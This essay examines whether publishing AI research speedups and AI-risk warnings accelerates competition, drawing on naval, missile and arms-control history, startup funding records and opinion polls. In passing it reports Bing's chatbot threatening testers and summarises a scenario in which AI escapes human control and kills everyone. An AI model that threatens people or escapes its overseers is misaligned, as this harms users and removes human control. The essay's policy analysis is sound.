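In the winter of 1908–09, the British Admiralty feared that Germany was building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) faster than it admitted. Much of the German programme was public. A law of 1908 provided for four capital ships a year, and British observers could count the hulls under construction. But they couldn't see how many guns, turrets and armour plates German firms were making in advance. Reports of early contracts, stockpiled nickel and new plant at the arms maker Krupp suggested that Germany could finish its ships well ahead of schedule. Some of these reports came from the head of a British gun factory that was seeking orders.

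In March 1909 the British government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern capital ships by the spring of 1912. The German government said it wouldn't have 13 until the end of 1912. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, suggested that each side let the other's naval attachés see the ships being built, but Germany didn't agree, and Britain had no way to check the assurance.

The slogan of the public campaign for more capital ships was "We want eight and we won't wait." Britain ordered two in 1908–09, eight in 1909–10, and five in each of the next two years. When the government confirmed the last four of the eight, it also cited Austrian and Italian plans, so Germany wasn't the only reason for the increase.

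Germany had nine such ships in the spring of 1912 and 13 at the end of the year. It had in fact placed some contracts early, but the ships weren't finished any sooner. Germany's building rate barely responded to Britain's, staying at the four ships a year set by law until 1911.

The scare resembles the current dispute over AI more closely than the missile cases do, because the Admiralty was trying to judge a speedup. It could see the stock of ships and the official schedule but not the early stages of production, so it planned for the worst. An inspection would probably have reduced the British order, though this is uncertain because many of the people demanding eight ships had wanted a bigger navy all along.

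### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. Both superpowers had announced satellite projects in 1955, so the launch surprised officials less than it surprised the public.

The United States responded with much more than a satellite of its own. Within a year it had set up NASA and a defence agency for advanced research, put federal money into science teaching, approved development of the Minuteman missile and brought forward its first missile-carrying submarines.

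Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many. Many Americans still took one spectacular success as a sign of a large arsenal. President Eisenhower had reason to be calmer, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. But he couldn't publish the pictures without admitting to the flights, so the evidence stayed secret.

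A research speedup published without context can have the same effect. Commentators have announced several "Sputnik moments" in AI, and the comparison has become a cliché.

### The missile gap

In 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union called this spying and refused, which kept its weakness hidden. After Sputnik, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that didn't exist.

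American satellites first returned usable film in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missile launchers. By September, with more photographs, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. A month later the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, described American superiority in a public speech.

American missile building didn't slow once credible figures were available, although Emery-Xu and colleagues thought such figures might have prevented the race. The United States went from a few dozen land-based long-range missiles in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967, with another 656 on submarines.

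President Kennedy had expanded the missile programmes in the spring of 1961, before the intelligence agencies revised their estimate, and programmes under way are hard to cut. Officials also planned against what the Soviet Union might build over the next decade, which photographs could not show. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The revised estimate may still have limited the total, because McNamara turned down Air Force requests for two or three times as many Minuteman missiles.

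Gilpatric's speech also showed Moscow that its bluff had failed. In 1962 the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Historians give several reasons for the deployment and the buildup, but the disclosure clearly didn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept being behind.

### Revealing enough to verify, but not enough to exploit

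If states fear that a rival will cheat on an arms agreement, they could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a formal model to explain why they seldom do. One state could arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G more than being caught and punished. A deal spares both sides the cost of an arms race, and this saving, S, is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for good behaviour. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the deal only if

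[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1. If a secret attempt has a 5% chance of success per period, the watcher needs to detect at least 16% of failed attempts, and if the chance is 10%, at least 44%. Here, doubling the pace of secret work nearly triples the detection rate required, so a research speedup makes any agreement harder to police even if everybody knows about it.

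Monitoring must also be safe for the state that admits inspectors, who may learn how to attack it or discover that it is weak. If preventing cheating requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases include the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the United States might use the inspectors' information to organise a coup, while senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

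In all these cases, including the missile gap, a state was secretive because it was weak. In Iraq and the missile gap, outsiders suspected the state was strong. Chan and colleagues expect lagging AI companies to hesitate to report their efficiency gains. A company that publishes its own speedup may therefore overestimate silent competitors that are actually behind.

### The agreements of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side's missile defences to two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Under both agreements, each side would use its own satellites and other instruments, rather than inspectors, to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere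 with the other's instruments or deliberately hide what those instruments were meant to detect.

Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers. They attribute SALT I's success to better satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary. That can't be the whole explanation, because satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, and a freeze in 1964 would have made a large American lead permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers built or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones, so it had less to lose by stopping.

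Mutual observation let each side check the limits on missile defence, but both sides wanted those limits for other reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage in negotiating the missile defence treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance. The American defence system also had weak political support at home, where the Senate had approved it by a single vote in 1969.

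The buildup slowed where the agreements applied. The number of land-based launchers stopped growing, and the United States completed only one missile defence site, which it closed in 1976. But the interim agreement didn't limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their warhead totals kept rising through the 1970s. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, says only that such pacts "arguably" kept the arms race from getting worse.

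Very little of this observation was public. The American government didn't officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978, and the Soviet delegation negotiated largely from American counts of Soviet missiles. Both governments could rely on what they saw without publishing it.

### What states choose to reveal

Governments also disclose military information when no treaty requires it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it still works in a war. They expect states to reveal a capability more often if it could be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it.

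A research speedup figure meets the second condition fairly well, since a rival can't neutralise the speedup by reading about it. This may be one reason companies publish figures while keeping their methods secret. A rival can still copy the speedup, however. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long.

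Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* notes that countries can reveal a weapon to provoke competitors into spending on defences against something they only partly understand. An AI company might likewise publish speedup figures in the hope of pushing rivals into costly projects. But wasted spending on countermeasures mostly hurts the rival, while hurried AI development can endanger everyone.

### When openness calmed rivals and when it alarmed them

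In 1909 and 1957, the alarmed side saw one striking indicator and had to guess the total. In 1972, each side could count nearly everything the launcher freeze covered. Partial openness can therefore be worse than secrecy or a full count. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that faster news can at first rule out a slowdown, though in 1909 and 1957 the cause was fear.

In 1961 the United States learned from a full count that it was ahead, but it kept building because it had no agreement under which a low Soviet number would lead to a lower American one. In 1972 each government could use a count to check whether the other was keeping a promise. The two sides were also closer to level, which may have mattered as much. Armstrong's model associates near-equality with danger, but here it made a freeze acceptable.

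Being deceived was also more dangerous for Britain in 1909 than for either superpower in 1972. Jervis argued that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't need to react to the first ambiguous sign. By 1972 each superpower could have retaliated after any attack, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Britain depended on its navy for food and protection from invasion, so it had no comparable margin of safety.

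### Why AI research is harder to watch than missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that civilian uses alone don't rule out arms control, because almost all technology has them. The prospects for an agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the military and the economy. A missile silo is easy to identify because it takes a long time to dig, shows up in photographs and has no civilian use. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and when the technology is widespread, that access reveals more secrets. Agreements are least likely when both problems occur together.

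AI research is hard to monitor without exposing its secrets. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions, training a new model or running research agents. Even OpenAI's figures for one group of models were misleading in August 2026, when chips moved from Astra to other work. Inspectors inside could see more, but the computers they would need to examine also hold a company's most valuable methods.

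Disclosing an AI research speedup also carries a greater risk of copying than disclosing a missile count did. Knowing how many Minuteman missiles the United States had did not help the Soviet Union build one. To check a speedup properly, an auditor would have to see which tasks the AI agents perform, how staff supervise them and where they fail, which is much of what a competitor would want to know. Publishing only the figure gives away less, though a follower may still learn from it that investing in coding agents is worthwhile. In 1987 the superpowers solved a similar problem for intermediate-range missiles by agreeing to put a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Nobody has yet shown that an equivalent for research speed would work.

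The 1972 agreements limited the number of launchers, whereas AI companies are publishing the rate of their research progress. Launchers are built slowly, so if satellites missed a month of silo construction, they would detect it the next month. If AI research is accelerating, last month's figure is a less reliable guide to next month's gap between companies. Even with about three years between its warning and the date it feared, the British Admiralty ordered eight ships before it could find out whether the warning was true.

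## Warnings that drew people and money into AI

Britain and Germany were already building capital ships when the naval scare of 1909 began, so it could only change how many they built. A warning can also bring in people who weren't competing at all. Some critics say that writing about the dangers of AI has done this several times, because readers became convinced that the technology was possible and decided to build it.

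### Pointing at an idea without explaining it

Information can do harm even without instructions. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes several ways true information creates risk. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen creates a data hazard, because someone could use the details directly. The insight that fission could be used to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team can work out the details itself.

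An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and has to search for the best one. If a country talks mainly about defending itself against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

Most people attracted by warnings about AI don't want to do harm, but like those who do, they have to search through many options. An investor can back any of thousands of projects, and a talented engineer can work on almost anything. When a company warns that AI is speeding up AI research, it reveals no method, but it shows investors and engineers where well-informed people expect the biggest gains.

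Bostrom counts only true information, so a mistaken forecast isn't an attention hazard in his sense, even if it attracts just as much money.

A warning that someone read before going into AI did harm only if that person would otherwise have done something else, and if what they did made AI development faster or less careful. Founders can report what they read, but they can't reliably say what they would have done without reading it.

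### Whether safety writing helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Sam Altman, who wrote on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, Altman credited him with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few respectable people would discuss the subject, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

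Altman had a motive for saying so. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less accused him and his peers of bringing about the end of humanity, and Altman's compliment shifted some of the blame back to Yudkowsky. Altman was also recalling events from more than seven years before, and he had no part in founding DeepMind.

Other sources give the DeepMind story some support. Two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 around a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run, and journalists say that Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. But Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, so he already had the idea. He and Hassabis got an introduction from Yudkowsky's circle, and perhaps earlier funding. Much larger sums followed once DeepMind had results. Google bought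 the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, shortly after DeepMind had shown a program that learned to play Atari video games.

OpenAI's origins are documented in writing from the time, which is better evidence than later recollection. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a second part, he thanked the head of Yudkowsky's institute, among others, for reading drafts. In May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. The email may overstate Altman's fears, because he was trying to persuade Musk, who had been publicly warning about AI since 2014. Even so, it shows how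 someone can fully accept a warning and treat it as a reason to enter the race.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they feared Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator. Some of their colleagues later left to form Anthropic. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after these events, so his account is second-hand.

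His explanation fits Altman's. Distrusting the head of a rival company is a reason to spend a fortune competing with him only if you believe that his product could give him enormous power, and the safety writers had been spreading that belief. The evidence can't show whether OpenAI's founders needed their warnings. Sutskever had helped build the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and he would probably have worked on ambitious AI somewhere.

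### "Situational Awareness" among investors and officials

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that huge numbers of automated AI researchers could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He was thus forecasting a research speedup of at least tenfold, two years before companies published detailed figures of their own. He also predicted that the American government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a project like the Manhattan Project, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

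The essay seems to have drawn money to Aschenbrenner himself. He had set up an investment firm backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the summer of 2025 the firm reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

The $1.5 billion isn't the same as $1.5 billion of extra AI development. Some of his backers were already prominent AI investors, and the firm put much of its money into listed companies such as chipmakers and electricity producers. A fund that buys shares from another investor gives the company no cash, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. Measuring the essay's effect would require knowing where these clients would otherwise have invested. If they would have chosen other AI funds, the effect on the race is small.

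The claim about officials rests mostly on timing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, five months after the essay. Aschenbrenner had used the same comparison, but so had many others writing about AI. The commission had held a hearing on AI and other emerging technologies that February, before the essay came out.

The two proposals also differ in substance. Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge of the leading researchers and put them behind military-grade security, while the commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It is plausible but unproven that the essay changed the recommendation. The commission's drafts and staff correspondence could show whether it did, for instance if AGI entered the text only after June.

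### What a reader in the White House took from "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research. At the story's peak, the company's AI systems speed up research about fiftyfold. China steals one of the company's models and stays close behind. "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, both countries keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down in time to regain control of their systems.

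Bostrom has a separate category, the evocation hazard, for the risk that a vivid description will set off reactions that dry prose about the same events would not. A reader of "AI 2027" could come away dreading the first ending, or mainly remembering that China was a few months behind.

Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know. He worried that China would continue during an American pause and that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

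This is direct evidence that a warning reached a senior official, and it is stronger than most of the evidence for "Situational Awareness". It doesn't show that the scenario made Vance more eager to race. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. If anything, he sounded more worried afterwards, because he treated a pause as a serious question. An official who had shown no interest in AGI, read the scenario and then asked for a budget would be stronger evidence of an attention hazard.

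### The start-ups built around self-improvement

The many laboratories founded in 2025 and 2026 offer a better test because their founding dates and funding are public. In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay warning that AI might eventually build its own successors. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase "recursive self-improvement" then "erupted on social media", and lists the Japanese company Sakana AI among those that took advantage.

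| Organisation | First public sign | Money raised | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | December 2025 | $335 million by January 2026 | Designing AI chips takes years |
| Mirendil | By mid-March 2026 | $200 million, announced in June | Large laboratories keep automated AI research to themselves |
| Recursive Superintelligence | By mid-April 2026 | $650 million, announced in May | The fastest path to superintelligence |
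| Sakana AI's RSI Lab | June 2026 | No sum announced | Japan has less computing power than its rivals |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion, announced in December | AI is becoming able to automate research |
| Noeri | November 2026 | $110 million | Specialised AI costs companies less |

The first three had started before Anthropic's essay. At Ricursive, two former Google researchers use AI to design the chips that AI runs on. VKTR quotes one of them, Anna Goldie, as saying that slow chip design is holding the field back. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* makes the same commercial case, putting the cost of designing one of the most advanced chips at $600–650 million, much of it for human labour.

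Mirendil, whose founders left Anthropic in December 2025, began negotiating its funding before the essay appeared and announced the deal afterwards. By mid-March it was seeking $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, reported that the deal announced on 24 June was for $200 million at the same valuation. If the essay affected the deal at all, it is unlikely to account for more than the additional $25 million.

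API Evangelist's *AIがAIを作る* (2026) dates Sakana's announcement to 5 June, at most four days after Anthropic's. That is too little time to build a research programme. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana lists work on AI that improves AI going back to 2024, including an agent that rewrote its own code and more than doubled its score on a software-engineering test. Anthropic's essay may still have affected the timing of the announcement and the laboratory's name.

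Sakana's reasons matter more for racing than its timing. It believes that self-improvement can work on modest computing budgets, which would let countries that could never afford the largest data centres build their own advanced AI. If investors and governments outside the United States and China agree, publicity about self-improvement could draw in competitors that publicity about giant data centres would have discouraged.

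Discovery Loop launched two months after the essay and raised nearly twice as much as any other organisation in the table. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind's top researchers* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Jeff Dean, saying that the founders "were all starting to see the possibility" of automating scientific and engineering work. They didn't need to learn of it from Anthropic, because they had watched AI develop from inside Google, where one of them, Quoc Le, had led a project on using machine learning to design machine learning systems.

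The dates give little support to the idea that the June essay led to these companies. Ricursive and Recursive had raised a combined $985 million before it appeared. The two start-ups that launched after it, Discovery Loop and Noeri, raised $1.31 billion, but $1.2 billion of that went to Discovery Loop, whose founders were well known enough to raise a large sum at any time. All six projects also appeared after "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027", and the dates alone don't rule out that those works influenced them.

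### Whether the idea was already obvious

People who doubt that warnings do much harm often argue that everyone in the field already knew AI could be used to improve AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. Dina writes that the largest laboratories privately believe the fastest way to build better AI is to use AI to do it.

Bostrom anticipated this reply, arguing that further discussion of a public idea can still do harm by making the idea more prominent. But extra prominence matters less as an idea becomes familiar. In 2010, an introduction to one willing investor could make a real difference to a company aiming at AGI. By early 2026, investors wanted to put more money into Recursive Superintelligence than the company had set out to raise, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*.

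Pitch documents written before a warning that already describe the business would show that the warning didn't supply the idea. Mirendil's negotiations in March come close to meeting that test. Measuring a warning's effect on outsiders, such as pension funds or ministries, would require comparing those that read it with similar ones that didn't.

### Whether results drew more money than warnings

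Two venture capital firms justify their investments by what AI can now do. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by Google's venture capital arm GV, bases its case on the line "AI is code, and now AI can code". In *Mirendil*, written for Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) cites "real signs of models doing meaningful AI research". Neither mentions a warning. But both are advertisements, and a fund has little reason to tell its clients that a warning about human extinction prompted an investment.

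Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 research start-ups founded over two years, which raised $23 billion between them. Ámbito's *Neolabs* describes two new laboratories with aims other than self-improvement that each raised about $1 billion in 2026: Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train AI with less data and computing power, and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on AI that understands the physical world. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion isn't much more than that, so investors don't seem to have paid a large premium for self-improvement. With so few companies to compare, though, differences in the founders' reputations could easily hide a premium.

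Safe Superintelligence doesn't fit this reply well. Sutskever founded it in 2024 with safe superintelligence as its only product, and Singh puts its reported funding at $8 billion, over three times what the start-ups in the table raised together. Its name refers to both the promise of superintelligence and its danger. Investors may have backed it only because of Sutskever's record, but part of what he offered them was a solution to that danger.

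The reply also does little to defend publishing research speedups. If results attract more money than warnings, a figure showing that AI makes engineers several times as productive could attract money even with a warning attached, because the figure is itself a result. Start-ups already use such figures to promote themselves. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced Discovery Loop's funding and claimed that its staff are "at least 10x as productive per person" as what they had seen elsewhere, without saying how the company measured this. Researchers could separate the effect of the figure from that of the warning by giving investors the same speedup figure with and without the warning and asking how much they would invest.

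Start-ups spend much of the money they raise on computing power. In July 2026, Recursive signed a $410 million agreement to run its automated research on Amazon's cloud (Amazon, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, 2026). The deal is worth nearly two thirds of what the company had raised by May.

### Whether silence would have been safer

Enthusiasts would have promoted self-improving AI anyway, so if worried people had kept quiet, investors and officials would have heard only from those who wanted to build it. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable.

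In 1940, American physicists working on fission withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. This probably slowed the Germans, who got a misleading result from impure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But American journals also stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. AI companies that publish speedups but withhold their methods may slow rivals in the same way, but they also tell everyone that the subject matters.

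Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't reliably keep people from investing in it, either. Discovery Loop's backers include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, and LeCun, who has long dismissed such fears.

Warnings may nevertheless have changed who leads the field. Without them, a company with no interest in safety might have reached the frontier first, and fewer researchers would have learned to look for the dangers. To judge whether these benefits outweigh the harm, one would have to compare the people warnings drew into safety work with those they drew into competition, though Anthropic's founders would belong in both groups.

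## 2023, when visible progress brought both calls for caution and new competition

The warnings that reached the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had few readers. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model. Throughout 2023, companies, investors, scientists and governments reacted to AI they could try for themselves, so the year gives early evidence on whether visible progress leads to racing or restraint.

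They could see how capable the models were, but no frontier developer was publishing figures on how much AI sped up its research, and OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size. ChatGPT was also a product that could take customers from rivals, unlike a speedup figure.

### How Google and Microsoft reacted to ChatGPT

Google learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted chatbots despite their flaws and that a rival would take the risk of releasing one. It learned little about the technology, because its own researchers had developed the methods behind ChatGPT and it had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival it, as Grant and Metz reported for *The New York Times* that December. Google also had reasons to keep LaMDA out of its search engine. Chatbots made things up and could produce hate speech. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason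 to click on adverts.

Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". The company reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products in time for a conference in May. It also asked its founders for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

Google thus went through most of the steps by which publicity is supposed to speed up a race. It is less clear whether the company gave up safety work to move faster. Trust and Safety staff mostly deal with abuse of a company's products, and some of those who moved may have been working to make the new ones safe. A presentation that *The New York Times* described in January is stronger evidence of a trade-off, because in it Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI.

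Microsoft, a distant second in search, stood to gain from upsetting the market. In January it announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and on 7 February it launched a version of Bing built on an OpenAI model. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. *Search War!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the two announcements as a display of firepower and hubris, and adds that the Chinese company Baidu joined in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seemed to welcome Google's alarm, saying he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

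Both products suffered from the haste. An advert for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot threatened some testers and declared its love for another, so Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges but kept the product running.

In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up progress and help the company build more capable systems responsibly.

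Nearly three years later the roles were reversed. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. According to Fortune (2025), he promised in a memo to release a new reasoning model within a week. In both cases a company reacted within weeks to a product its customers could switch to.

### Where the new money went

According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Total private investment in AI fell that year, so investors probably moved much of this money from other kinds of AI. The shift still added to competition among developers of large models.

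Elon Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, and later that month signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models. In July he introduced xAI to the public and said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. Altman had reasoned in much the same way before founding OpenAI. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

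The pause also would not have slowed xAI. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no model, so it could have spent the six months catching up. Musk may still have been sincere, since he had been warning about AI for years.

### What the calls for caution obliged anyone to do

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter that Musk signed, was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. It called for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio was one of the most prominent scientists to sign (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023), and the institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed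 that other AI research could continue. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment when the letter came out, according to Fortune (2023).

OpenAI had already written that developers might "at some point" need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The institute quoted this and replied that the point had come. The two therefore disagreed more about when to slow down than about whether slowing down would ever be justified.

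| Date in 2023 | Event | Main proposal or promise | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Pause letter | No training beyond GPT-4 for six months | None |
| 16 May | Senate hearing | Altman suggested government licences for the most capable models | None |
| 30 May | Extinction-risk statement | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | None |
| 21 July | White House commitments | Test models before release, guard them against theft, develop labels for AI-made content | A promise, with no penalty for breaking it |
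| 30 October | President Biden's executive order | Set safety standards and monitor the largest models | Developers had to report very large training runs and safety tests to the government |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | Cooperate internationally on the risks of advanced AI | None in law; some companies agreed to let governments test models before release |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It did not commit them to anything, but each could see the others publicly call the danger serious. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this might slightly raise a firm's trust that its rivals would stop if they had to.

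Seven companies made the White House commitments in July, and eight more followed in September. xAI was not among them. None of the 15 promised to develop AI more slowly.

Only the executive order required developers to disclose anything. It applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so a company could have trained a similar model without reporting it. The reports also went only to the American government, so rivals would have learned nothing about each other from them.

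At Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that addressed the risks of advanced AI but set no limits on its development.

### Whether public concern followed the new models

Since December 2022, Pew Research Center has used the same question to ask Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A 2021 version described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The overall figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and those for young adults from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

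| Survey | More excited | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% |

The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release and found almost no change in concern. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months. That period included the releases of Bing's chatbot and GPT-4, as well as the pause letter, the extinction-risk statement and the Senate hearing, so the survey can't separate the effect of the models from that of the warnings.

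Public concern stayed flat overall even though the models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4, so concern does not simply follow capability. In the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, taken about three weeks after Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI, concern was two points higher than in 2025, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Concern did grow among young adults, but worries about jobs may explain that better than new models do. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

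Polls immediately found wide support for a pause. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause "on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of these adults, 41% supported a pause strongly and 28% somewhat, 13% opposed it, and 18% weren't sure.

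That wording mentions only one side's arguments, so YouGov tested it a few days later on 1,000 adult citizens, split at random into three groups:

- with no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it;
- with the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it;
- with critics' arguments added, 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

Each group had only about 330 people, so the differences between them could easily be chance. Support under the original wording fell eight points in about a week, a larger change. That may be because news of the letter had faded, or because the question order and the sample were different.

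AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected about 28 surveys from that year. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 51% of respondents favoured a pause on AI research after reading arguments for and against. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 49% favoured a legally enforced pause. Support ranged from about half to two thirds, depending on who asked and how.

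By 2026 more people seemed to want AI to slow down. In a poll of 2,140 adults that September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When the consultancy Public First asked the nearest question from 2023, 33% wanted to slow development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to speed it up. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but both offered a middle option, and the gap is large.

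CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because of China. A politician can therefore find majority support for both caution and speed.

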